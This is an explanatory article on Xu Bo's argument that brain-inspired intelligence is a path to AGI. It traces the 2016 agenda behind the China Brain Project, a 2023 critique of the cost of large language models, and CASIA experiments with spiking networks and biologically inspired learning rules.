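# Xu Bo on brain-inspired intelligence as a path to artificial general intelligence

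## The case for learning from the brain before large language models, 2016

Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) is artificial intelligence (AI) whose structure, learning rules or hardware draw on how brains process information. Engineers have drawn on the brain since the 1940s, when work on artificial neural networks began. In China the idea became part of a national research programme in 2016. Xu Bo (徐波), a speech and language researcher who directed the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing, was one of the scientists who argued for it in public. Over the following decade, Xu and a changing group of co-authors came to present the study of the brain as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most of the AI industry instead pursued scaling, which means improving a model by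 adding parameters, training data and computation.

Xu studied at Zhejiang University and took a doctorate at CASIA, according to *Bo Xu*, a staff page at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) that also lists Xu as head of the university's automation department. Xu's public case starts with Poo, Xu and Tan (2016), *Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence Technology*, an overview from July 2016 written with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo (蒲慕明) and the computer-vision specialist Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛). Xu was then director of CASIA and deputy director of the Academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, a joint centre that the Academy had founded in August 2014 for brain science alone and widened to AI the next year. Xu ran the centre's department for brain-inspired devices and systems, which covered chips, robots, human-machine cooperation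 and new computing devices, though the team for new devices did not yet have a leader. Five years later, two analysts at Georgetown University, Hannas and Chang (2021), still named Xu as CASIA's director in *China's “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*.

### Ordinary and spiking neurons

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.3, which is positive, so the output is also 0.3. A network consists of layers of these neurons. Its weights and a few similar numbers, together known as parameters, determine what it computes.

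The perceptron, an early network with a single layer of adjustable weights, could learn those weights from examples. But Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it could not represent "exclusive or", the rule that the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With two inputs, a perceptron switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To follow the rule, it must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ is at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1, where it should be off.

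A second layer gets around this but creates the problem of how to adjust weights far from the output. The standard solution is backpropagation. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process over many examples.

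A spiking neuron works over time, accumulating input from one moment to the next and sending a discrete pulse only when its charge reaches a threshold. Take a unit that keeps half its charge at each step, receives 0.6 each time and has a threshold of 1. Its charge is 0.6 after the first step, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 after the second and 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 after the third, so it fires at step three and drops back to zero. An input of 0.7 makes it fire every second step, while an input of 0.5 never makes it fire, because the charge approaches 1 but never reaches it. The pulse rate therefore rises with the strength of the input, as the physiologist Edgar Adrian found in real nerves.

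Spiking neural networks attract engineers because nothing needs to happen between pulses. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Recent Advances and Application for Spiking Neural Networks*, count this low-power, event-driven operation among the networks' main advantages, along with their rich behaviour over time. Exploiting it fully requires a neuromorphic chip, a processor that keeps memory and computation together and works only when pulses arrive. The networks are hard to train because backpropagation depends on small changes in a weight causing small changes in the output, and a pulse either occurs or does not. Researchers have therefore also looked for training methods based on synaptic plasticity, the way connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with activity.

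### What was wrong with the AI of 2016

In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo program beat a human world champion at Go. Poo and colleagues called this the most stunning of the field's recent results, and listed it with IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, its quiz-show winner Watson, Apple's Siri and Google's self-driving car. They argued that all of these were special-purpose systems, and that people had to turn each problem into a particular kind of computation before the machine could start on it.

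This is the root of their first complaint, that AI adapts poorly. A computer in the tradition of Alan Turing needs people to formally define the part of the world it deals with, so human understanding limits what it can describe and solve. AI in 2016 depended on people to type in knowledge or label large sets of examples afresh for each problem. It also had trouble picking out what matters from a flood of sights and sounds, which a brain does constantly.

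Their second complaint was that AI systems lacked generality. Speech recognition, image processing and machine translation each used their own models and training data. A single system could not do two of these jobs, and nothing learned in one carried over to another, whereas a brain uses the same equipment to perceive, analyse, decide and control movement. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. Of the faults they listed, this is the one that large language models (networks with billions of parameters that learn from text to predict the next token) later did the most to remove.

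The third complaint was about energy, and it was the only one that Poo and colleagues backed with numbers. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPU cores and 176 GPUs, the graphics processors on which most neural networks run, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If each GPU drew 250 watts, a typical figure for the time, the GPUs alone used 44 kilowatts, some 2,200 times as much as a brain, which does much more than play Go. Tao and Chen (2016) made the same point with an older example in *Current Status and Consideration on Brain-like Computing Chip and Brain-like Intelligent Robot*. Google Brain had needed some ten thousand general-purpose processors and several days to learn to recognise the faces of cats.

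Poo and colleagues supported the claim that only the brain does better on all these counts with a long quotation from a 2012 report to the European Commission on the Human Brain Project, the European plan to simulate a brain on supercomputers. According to the report, no artificial system matches the brain at adapting to new surroundings, learning new skills, working despite damage or saving energy. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have disputed this. But the passage comes from a report on a brain-simulation project, and it shows only that brains are better, not that copying them is the best way to catch up.

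As a remedy, Poo, Xu and Tan proposed a system that can learn on its own, designed around cooperation between several brain regions, several senses and several tasks. They wanted researchers to study how small stimuli steer a neural network and how the whole network changes over time, how sight, hearing and touch work together, how long-term and short-term memory feed into decisions, and how vision guides movement. This research was meant to produce models and learning methods with a basis in both biology and mathematics. The overview sets out a research agenda but gives no learning rule, architecture or test of whether the resulting system had succeeded. It refers to a "new generation" of AI without setting a date for it, and does not mention AGI.

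The neuroscientist Poo was a little more specific the following year, at a Beijing seminar that CASIA (2017) reported, and asked for AI that learns quickly, is versatile and saves energy. Poo said that a brain changes its own structure substantially over decades, whereas an AI system's learning structure is static, and thought that this plasticity might be what AI needed. Xu's later experiments with learning rules took a similar direction.

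### How much of the brain to borrow

The programme depended on knowing enough about the brain to copy it, and the 2016 overview itself gives much of the reason to doubt that anyone did. Poo and colleagues wrote that the structure of the circuits behind brain functions, and how they process information, remained extremely unclear. They expected that identifying all the types of neuron in a mouse brain and mapping their connections would take at least 10 to 15 years, and that a monkey's brain might take 20 to 30 or more. After ten years of highly detailed simulation, the Swiss Blue Brain project had more or less completed a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue, from one brain region. Poo and colleagues conceded that such work was still far from simulating cognition.

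They answered that useful findings arrive long before the full map. Over the previous decade, neuroscientists had learned to switch particular circuits in mice on and off with light, and so establish which activity causes which behaviour. Bi Guoqiang, a neuroscientist at the joint centre, gave a similar reply to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. Bi called the lack of knowledge about the brain the field's core difficulty, but held that researchers could build simplified models now, use AI to analyse brain data, use the results to improve AI, and repeat the cycle. He also thought that the simple networks then in use had fundamental limits in efficiency, power consumption and generality, and saw no way for them to produce true intelligence.

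Xu discussed the matter in *Research Status and Developments of Brain-inspired Intelligence*, a companion article written with Liu Chenglin and Zeng Yi, both of CASIA. It appeared in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2016), which carried nine articles on brain science and brain-inspired AI. They argued that partial borrowing from the brain already helps, but that human-level AI will need deeper borrowing. Their goal was a system that resembles the brain in its mechanisms and people in its behaviour. The aim of brain-like mechanisms sets the programme apart, since an engineer who cared only about human-like behaviour could use any mechanism that worked.

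The history in the overview gives examples of partial borrowing from the brain. Some early networks took their learning theory from Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The convolutional network, the standard tool for image recognition in 2016, drew on Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, an earlier network for recognising visual patterns. Other researchers followed the brain more closely. Tomaso Poggio's HMAX model imitated the pathway along which the human brain processes images, Chris Eliasmith's SPAUN simulated several cooperating brain regions, and Jeff Hawkins's Hierarchical Temporal Memory copied the six layers of the cortex.

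None of those deeper copies is among the successes that Poo, Xu and Tan listed, from Deep Blue to AlphaGo. The overview also credits the rise of deep learning to computing power and data rather than biology. Besides "exclusive or", Minsky had named a shortage of computing power as an obstacle, and it held neural networks back until GPUs and large data sets made it possible to train many layers. Poo and colleagues concluded that even a deep network is a crude imitation of the nervous system and learns far less flexibly than a person. A reader in 2016 could as easily have concluded that a crude imitation can achieve a lot with enough data and hardware.

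A department under Liu, who also headed the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, was responsible for modelling at the joint centre. Liu's own field had long involved both brains and machines. In the interview *Liu Chenglin: From Pattern Recognition to Brain-Inspired Research* (2016), Liu explained that one of the two meanings of "pattern recognition" is how living things, chiefly the human brain, perceive their surroundings. One team in the department analysed data on whole-brain networks, and Zeng's team built brain-like network models at several scales. Liu's team worked on perception that combines several senses, and Zong Chengqing's team worked on language and knowledge.

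Xu co-authored some of the work on spiking neural networks from this period. *Improving multi-layer spiking neural networks by incorporating brain-inspired rules* (Zeng, Zhang and Xu, 2017), submitted in June 2016, introduced seven rules from brain research to improve the performance of these networks. CASIA also lists a 2016 conference paper, with Xu as the last of six authors, on a spiking network with memory modeled on the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories. Both papers adopt mechanisms from the brain, as the companion article recommended.

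### The China Brain Project

The 2016 articles also had a practical purpose. The government was about to start a large national project on the brain, and the overview set out what experts had agreed on in more than ten meetings over two years. The body of the plan is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One of its two wings is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and links between brains and machines. The planners aimed to bring China to the international front rank in all of these areas within 15 years, and into the lead in some.

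The computing wing adopted the agenda of Xu and colleagues almost item by item: theories of brain-inspired computing and new neural network models, neuromorphic processors, computers built from them, the software to run them, and robots that teach themselves and grow with their environment. Wang, Xu Li and colleagues (2016) describe in *Brain Science and Brain-like Intelligence Research in Chinese Academy of Sciences* how the Academy had already added brain-inspired intelligence to a priority programme that had set out to map connections in the brain.

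Accounts of when the project began differ by five years. Hannas and Chang date its approval to March 2016, and the overview described it in July as about to start. Poo, in *Initiate interdisciplinary brainstorming, promote cross-disciplinary integration in neuroscience*, wrote that the science ministry formally launched it in 2021. These dates are consistent if the programme Xu had argued for in 2016 was approved that year but not formally launched until five years later.

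Hannas and Chang read the project as a sign that China was betting on the brain as its route to advanced AI, and they repeat a description of it as putting brain-inspired AI ahead of other approaches. State documents partly support this reading. The national innovation programme of 2016 listed brain science and brain-inspired research among its major projects but not AI, and the AI development plan of July 2017 used the word "brain" 27 times. The project's design suggests a more modest commitment, since brain-inspired computing is one part of a plan centred on neuroscience.

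In a survey that Hannas and Chang cite, 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, as did 83 percent of specialists in brain-inspired work. Xu shared this view. Some time after the 2016 articles, Xu told *S&T Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, that "autonomous evolution is a bridge from weak artificial intelligence to general artificial intelligence". This goes further than the overview, which had called for systems that learn by themselves but had not said where they would lead. The usual Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. On that reading, Xu was promising the versatility that the overview had found missing, without claiming that AI would match people in every area.

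## The 2023 argument that large models are feasible but too costly

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could translate, summarise, write code and answer questions with a single network. It had much of the generality that Xu and colleagues had found missing in 2016. A year later, Xu and Mu-ming Poo wrote together again, publishing a short article in *National Science Review* titled *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (Xu and Poo, 2023). They accepted that such models could lead to AGI and objected mainly to their cost.

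### From a rival to a supplement

According to Xu and Poo, large language models "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI". In their view, the models had largely passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and were still improving with no upper limit in sight. The next step was to combine them with robots. The resulting "large embodiment models" would learn from text, as language models do, but would also perceive their surroundings, act on them and learn from the results.

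Their remark about the missing upper limit has held up well. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Models that do not reason this way have improved by 6 points a year. The best models still fall short of people at some kinds of work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

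Of the three faults that Xu and colleagues had found in 2016, Xu and Poo still complained only of energy use in 2023. They now praised large models' ability to generalise, and they expected robots to supply the learning from experience that was still missing. In 2016 Xu, Liu Chenglin and Zeng Yi had argued that human-level AI would require deeper borrowing from the brain. By 2023 Xu and Poo looked to the brain chiefly for ways to make large models affordable. They also hoped that new learning rules would make the models more flexible, but they did not name any ability that large models could never gain without such rules.

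### What the brain could offer

The article repeated the comparison with the brain, which runs 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections on 20 watts. Xu and Poo attributed this efficiency to evolution, which supplied many cell types and an overall wiring plan, and to childhood, when experience refines the wiring. Alan Turing had proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. Xu and Poo argued that even if nobody could do that, engineers could still learn from the adult brain.

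Their first suggestion concerned architecture. Developers enlarge models by adding neurons, layers and connections of the same kind, whereas a brain has many types of neuron with selective connections between them. Neuroscientists were now mapping which genes are active in which cells, and which types of cell connect to which. Xu and Poo called these maps a rich database for designing more efficient language models. Their view was more optimistic than the 2016 overview, but they did not describe any design based on the data.

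For learning, Xu and Poo wanted biologically plausible rules to improve or even replace backpropagation, which they considered computationally demanding. Under one such rule, spike timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker when it fires just after. The change depends only on the two neurons involved, so no error signal has to travel back from the network's output. Neuromodulators, chemicals that act on many connections at once, could then control how readily those connections change. Xu and Poo also saw room for compromises with backpropagation, such as feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights. Ordinary backpropagation needs exact copies of the forward weights to do this, and nobody has found such copies in real neurons.

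Cheaper learning would do little about the cost that worried them most, that of running a finished model for millions of users, because backpropagation takes place only during training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. A learning rule that needed no computation for the backward step would therefore cut the training cost to about a third, or further if it also needed fewer examples.

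Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips do address the running cost. An ordinary neuron with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 multiplications and adds the results. Since a pulse is either present or absent, a spiking neuron only has to add the weights of the inputs that fired. If 5 percent fire, it does 50 additions, or 500 if the network needs ten time steps to reach an answer. The chip's layout also saves the energy of moving weights in and out of a separate memory. Xu and Poo did not estimate how much a large model would save, and CASIA's SpikingBrain models did not appear until two years later.

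Mainstream developers have meanwhile found another way to leave most of a network idle, one that needs neither pulses nor neuromorphic chips. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only a few of its sections. *Six Large Models Go Online in the National Supercomputing Internet's AI Community* (Zhao, 2026) describes a Chinese example, Nex-N2.5 Max, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token.

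### When running a model costs more than training it

Xu and Poo introduced their complaint as one about energy, but the figures they gave for large models were in dollars and chips. Training ChatGPT had cost about $1.7 million on rented servers, and running it cost about 0.177 cents per 1,000 tokens, or $1.77 per million. The two costs are equal when

$1.7 million ÷ $1.77 per million tokens ≈ 960,000 million tokens,

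which is just under a trillion. A popular service gets there quickly. If 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, the bill would be $177,000 a day and would overtake the cost of training within ten days.

The rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six, so the total computation used to run a model matches that used to train it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Xu and Poo put the training data of a large model at around a trillion tokens, so the two would be equal at about three trillion. They were right that most of the cost of a widely used model comes from running it.

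It is less clear that this cost was prohibitive. They cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that replacing Google search with ChatGPT would take more than four million of Nvidia's A100 chips, and warned of a "catastrophic increase" if other services followed. Four million chips at 400 watts each, the rating of the more powerful version, would draw 1.6 gigawatts, as much as 80 million human brains, and use 14 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure cited in Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026). Converting Google, the world's largest search engine, would have added about 3 percent to that, not counting cooling.

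### Cheaper answers, higher totals

The figures from 2023 also went out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, an OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

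The annual fall in price slows from 75-fold when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Even at the slower rate, the performance that Xu and Poo were writing about would become about 100 times cheaper in three years, and at the average rate about 2,200 times cheaper. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

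These are prices, which can fall for reasons unrelated to energy. Fortune (2026) reported that a price war between Chinese companies was pushing down the price of tokens, and investors cover the losses of many AI companies. But if the price covers the electricity, it gives a rough upper limit on the energy used to answer a question. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 4 watt-hours, so the model would have used no more than that on a GPQA question, excluding training. A brain uses 4 watt-hours in 12 minutes, and a person could easily spend longer than that on a PhD-level physics question. For this kind of work, the brain may already have lost its energy advantage.

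The brain's 20-watt power consumption is still a standard argument. In an interview published by Ji (2026), *Zhang Xu: Brain-Inspired Intelligence Could Enter Every Home Within Five Years*, the neuroscientist Zhang Xu (张旭) said that an AI system on the scale of the brain needs 8 megawatts, which is 400,000 times as much. The comparison matches the two by size but doesn't account for how much work each does or how many people a single AI system serves at once.

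Xu and Poo's worry has proved better founded for total energy use. *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030* (James, 2026) gives a projection of 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, nearly as much as Japan uses today. Reaching that level from the 2024 figure at a steady rate would require growth of about 15 percent a year and put 2026 use at around 545 terawatt-hours. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), consumption surged that year despite tightening bottlenecks. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the agency was still warning of a doubling by 2030 in November 2026. The totals cover all data centres, including those that have little to do with AI.

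Xu and Poo had also written that energy costs "undoubtedly" constrain the commercial use of large models. So far the constraint has been weak. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. As AI became cheaper to run, companies ran far more of it. A brain-inspired model that used less energy per answer could well have the same effect, so total energy use would not necessarily fall.

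### Is Xu a critic of large models?

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless count Xu among the sceptics because of the article. Their report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, reviews public statements by leading Chinese scientists. They found widespread doubt that large language models could lead to general AI by themselves, though the scientists they quote disagree with one another quite a lot.

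Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the firmest of them. Zhu holds that adding parameters to existing models cannot produce general AI, and compares China's work on large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. In Zhu's view, the models lack a cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. The claim about mathematics has not held up well, as Zhao reports that Intern-S2, an open model from Shanghai, matches leading closed models on tests of rigorous mathematical proof. In a January 2025 interview summarised in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu advised China to explore several paths at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data".

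Zeng Yi (曾毅), Xu's colleague at CASIA and co-author in 2016, comes closest to saying that AI must be modeled on the brain. His team "firmly believes" that AI can become truly meaningful and beneficial only by mirroring the structure and mechanisms of the human brain and the laws of evolution. The statement, quoted by Hannas and colleagues, dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It therefore shows a commitment to the brain-inspired route but cannot be a judgment of later models.

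Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes three routes: models trained on large amounts of data, robots that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. Huang expects scaling to keep working but thinks that general AI will have to combine all three. Xu and Poo's view is much closer to Huang's than to Zhu's or Zeng's. They also wanted large models, robots and ideas from the brain, but with the large model as the foundation and the other two extending it.

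Hannas and colleagues rely entirely on the 2023 article for Xu's opinions. They correctly report that Xu and Poo expected robots and contact with the environment to help large models grow towards general AI, and they quote the passage about improving or replacing backpropagation. They omit the opening, where Xu and Poo call large models a feasible approach and set no upper limit on them. They also write that the networks behind large models "do not begin to emulate" the brain's complexity. Xu and Poo were milder, and credited brain wiring with inspiring some revised versions of the transformer, the design behind large language models.

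As further evidence, Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 Chinese research papers and picked out 24 as examples of work on problems that keep large models from becoming general. One of these, with Xu as last author, describes a brain-inspired algorithm to counter catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones. They take such papers as a sign that the scientists mean what they say in public. But someone can work on a fault in neural networks without thinking that the whole approach will fail, and hand-picked examples cannot show how common the doubts are. Xu was a critic in that Xu wanted to change how large models work and what they cost. The article does not support the stronger claim that Xu doubted they could lead to AGI.

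### CASIA's own large model

Xu's institute has itself invested in large models, called Zidong Taichu (紫东太初). The September 2026 version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, has about 9 billion parameters, accepts text, images and video, and is free to download. According to Yicai's *Zidong Taichu Open-Sources ZDTaichu5.0-9B* (2026), its developers built it for the physical world, emphasizing judging space, imagining a scene from another viewpoint and planning a robot's tasks. It ranked first among models of up to 10 billion parameters on eight of nine spatial understanding tests.

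The model is a fairly direct example of what Xu and Poo proposed in 2023, a language model extended towards robots. Judging by the published descriptions, it draws little on their ideas about the brain. Zhao reports that its language component is Qwen3.5-9B, a conventional large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that a separate component handles vision. Neither account mentions Xu, so the release is evidence of the institute's direction, not of Xu's personal opinion.

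A limited search of Chinese sources found no talk or interview from 2021 to 2026 in which Xu compares routes to AGI. Any account of Xu's position on large models therefore relies mostly on the 2023 article, which Xu wrote with Poo.

### The call for global governance

Xu and Poo ended by warning that control over large models could fall to a few corporations driven mainly by profit, and to individuals with uncertain motives. They thought the result could be as dangerous as unregulated nuclear power or biotechnology. They called for global governance of AGI, based on a consensus among all governments and industries and on thinking decades ahead. They admitted that political, social and cultural differences would make this hard, but considered it necessary "for the survival of humanity". They did not propose an institution, a treaty or a limit on development, and they did not consider how the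 cheaper AI they wanted would affect the danger. Lower costs would weaken the large corporations' control, but would also make powerful models available to more of the individuals whose motives worried them.

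## Experiments with richer learning rules and neurons, 2021 to 2024

In 2023 Xu and Poo hoped to improve or replace backpropagation with other learning rules, two of which came from their own experiments with Zhang Tielin (张铁林), a CASIA researcher who works on spiking networks. In 2024 Xu also co-authored a paper on the related idea that richer neurons could replace larger networks. All of this work used networks far smaller than a language model.

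### Letting a change spread backwards

The first rule goes back to an experiment Poo led in 1997. Many biologists at the time rejected backpropagation as a model of the brain, because electrical signals in a nerve cell cannot run backwards from output to input. Poo's team recorded from three connected neurons taken from the hippocampus. When they weakened a connection on the output side of one neuron, the connection on its input side weakened too, according to UC San Diego's *Strategy Used by Artificial Neural Nets Discovered in Memory Systems* (1997). The change could also spread sideways to the neuron's other connections, but never forwards. Poo believed this could be at least part of how a brain carries out backpropagation.

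Zhang, Poo, Xu and three colleagues turned the finding into a training method in *Self-backpropagation of synaptic modifications*, published in *Science Advances* in October 2021. Zhang's staff page at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences marks Xu as the corresponding author. *Emotional brain network decoded by biological spiking neural network*, a 2023 study that reused the method, describes a version with three layers. Input neurons feed a hidden layer, which feeds output neurons that receive the correct answer during training. Spike timing-dependent plasticity first adjusts the connections between the hidden and output layers. Part of each adjustment then passes back to the connections that feed the hidden layer. In simplified form, if w_ij is a connection into hidden neuron j and w_jk is a connection from it to output neuron k, then

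Δw_ij = λ × (sum of Δw_jk over all outputs k),

where λ is the fraction that passes back. The full method uses different fractions for strengthening and weakening. In ordinary networks, backpropagation calculates the changes at the output layer, and self-backpropagation carries them to a limited number of earlier connections.

Backpropagation also adds up what happens at a neuron's outputs, but it first multiplies each output's error by the weight of the connection leading there. Self-backpropagation saves computation by skipping this weighting, but it can make an output worse as a result. Suppose a hidden neuron has output weights of +1 and −1, and both outputs are too low by the same amount. The two weighted errors cancel, so backpropagation doesn't change the neuron's input weights. Under self-backpropagation, both output weights increase slightly, so the input weights increase too. The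 neuron becomes more active, which raises the first output but pushes the second even lower.

In small networks the omission seemed to do little harm. Zhang and colleagues found that self-backpropagation markedly reduced the computation needed by both spiking and ordinary networks on three benchmark tasks, without affecting their accuracy. *Multi-plasticity synergy with adaptive mechanism assignment for training spiking neural networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable comparison with a form of backpropagation adapted to spiking networks, which replaces the abrupt jump of a pulse with a smooth approximation. The two tasks were recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images, and telling apart 11 hand gestures filmed with an event camera.

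| Training method | Digits correct | Gestures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.89% | 96.21% |
| Self-backpropagation | 95.14% | 84.76% |
| Both | 98.99% | 96.18% |
| Both, plus a Hebbian rule | 99.52% | 97.22% |

Self-backpropagation alone made about four times as many mistakes as backpropagation on both tasks. Some of that gap may come from the set-up. Li and colleagues describe the conditions as matched, but they also list these digit scores as coming from runs with 10 time steps for self-backpropagation and 30 for backpropagation.

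Their best results came from combining all three rules. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the combination scored 92.12 percent against 90.55 percent for backpropagation. This supports the milder half of Xu and Poo's claim, that biological rules could improve backpropagation. It does not reduce the computation needed for training, though, because backpropagation still runs in full and also tunes the settings of the other two rules.

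### A chemical signal against forgetting

The second rule deals with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Task A needs w₁ to be 1, and task B needs w₁ + w₂ to be 3. After learning task A, the network has weights of 1 and 0. Backpropagation on task B raises both weights equally, to 2 and 1, which solves task B but ruins task A. If the network had changed only w₂, raising it to 2, it would have kept both skills.

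The brain seems to do something like this. In mice, learning different movements changes connections on different branches of a neuron, as *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* recounts. Findings of this kind inspired elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that keeps backpropagation but adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

(λ/2) × (sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² over all weights i).

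Here wᵢ* is the value of weight wᵢ after the network has learned the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the network protects old skills. In the example, F is large for w₁ and zero for w₂, so the network learns task B by changing w₂.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting*, took a different route, with Poo and Xu among the authors. Their method imitates the chemicals called neuromodulators. In outline,

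Δw = g(m) × (the change that spike timing alone would cause),

where m is the level of the simulated neuromodulator at a connection. The function g is nonlinear and treats strengthening and weakening differently, so the same pair of pulses can have different effects at different levels. A table of expected outcomes determines which connections receive how much of the chemical.

Huanqiu reported that the simulated dopamine spreads at the same time as the input signal, or even before it, so training needs only a forward pass and doesn't have to wait for the network to make an error. Zhang's team tested the method on five tasks in which the network had to learn new categories one after another. It learned quickly, forgot much less, and needed little computation. The researchers attributed this to sparse, targeted changes, like changing only w₂ in the example.

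Learning from a chemical signal that reaches the whole network is known to be slow when the network is large. Suppose a program changes all n weights slightly at random and receives a single score. The effects of the other weights act as noise that grows with the square root of n, while averaging over T trials reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of T. The program therefore needs about n trials to learn whether one weight moved in the right direction. For a large model with 100 billion parameters, the figure Xu and Poo gave, each adjustment would take about 100 billion trials. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, likewise reports that models in which a global chemical signal carries the error learn slowly and do not scale with network size.

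The method from 2023 partly avoids this by sending different amounts of the chemical to different connections, but someone has to supply the table that directs the chemical. For ten kinds of image, the correct label is enough to determine which outputs should be active. In a language model with dozens of layers, it is much harder to specify in advance what a neuron in the middle should do, and backpropagation determines this automatically.

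### One detailed neuron for four simple ones

In *Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, He Linxuan, Xu Yunhui and colleagues (2024) changed the neuron rather than the learning rule. They contrasted two ways to build more capable AI. Developers of large models add "external complexity" by making networks deeper, larger and wider. The alternative, "internal complexity" (内生复杂性), gives each neuron richer behaviour. Xu Bo is the eleventh of the paper's twelve authors, and Li Guoqi (李国齐) of CASIA is the last.

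Their detailed neuron was the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how electrically charged sodium and potassium particles flow through a nerve cell's membrane. It follows four quantities: the voltage and the state of three kinds of gate that let the particles through. The simple neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, like the spiking neuron that lost half its charge at each step in the 2016 example. Between pulses, its charge x follows

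dx/dt = input − leak × x.

If n is the fraction of one kind of gate that is open, and gates open at rate α and close at rate β, then

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn = α − (α + β)n.

This has the same form, with α as the input and α + β as the leak. The equations for the other two gates and the voltage can be rearranged in the same way. He and his colleagues could therefore match one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron to four connected integrate-and-fire neurons. They also proved that a network of detailed neurons can behave and perform the same as a larger network of simple ones.

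The simple neurons in this proof, however, differ from standard integrate-and-fire neurons, which have a fixed leak. Here the rates α and β depend on the voltage, so the leak changes from moment to moment, and much of the complexity has moved into these changing rates. The match also shows that four such neurons are enough to imitate a detailed one, but not that a useful task needs what the detailed neuron adds.

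A smaller network does not necessarily need less computation. According to *Implementation of a 12-Million Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Network on a Single Chip* (2020), simulating one millisecond takes 1,200 operations for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron and 5 for an integrate-and-fire neuron. Four ordinary integrate-and-fire neurons would need 20 operations, a sixtieth as many as one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, although the changing leaks would add to that.

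Detailed neurons can reduce computation only by reducing the number of connections. For example, if four simple neurons have 4,000 inputs each, and switching to detailed neurons cuts the number of neurons in every layer to a quarter, one detailed neuron with 1,000 inputs replaces the four. This assumption favors the detailed neurons. If every input needs one addition per millisecond, the four simple neurons take 4 × 4,005 = 16,020 operations and the detailed one takes 2,200, about a seventh as many. But if only 5 percent of the inputs fire, the simple neurons take 820 operations and the detailed one takes 1,250. Sparse pulses, which Xu and Poo had recommended to save energy, can therefore cancel the benefit of richer neurons.

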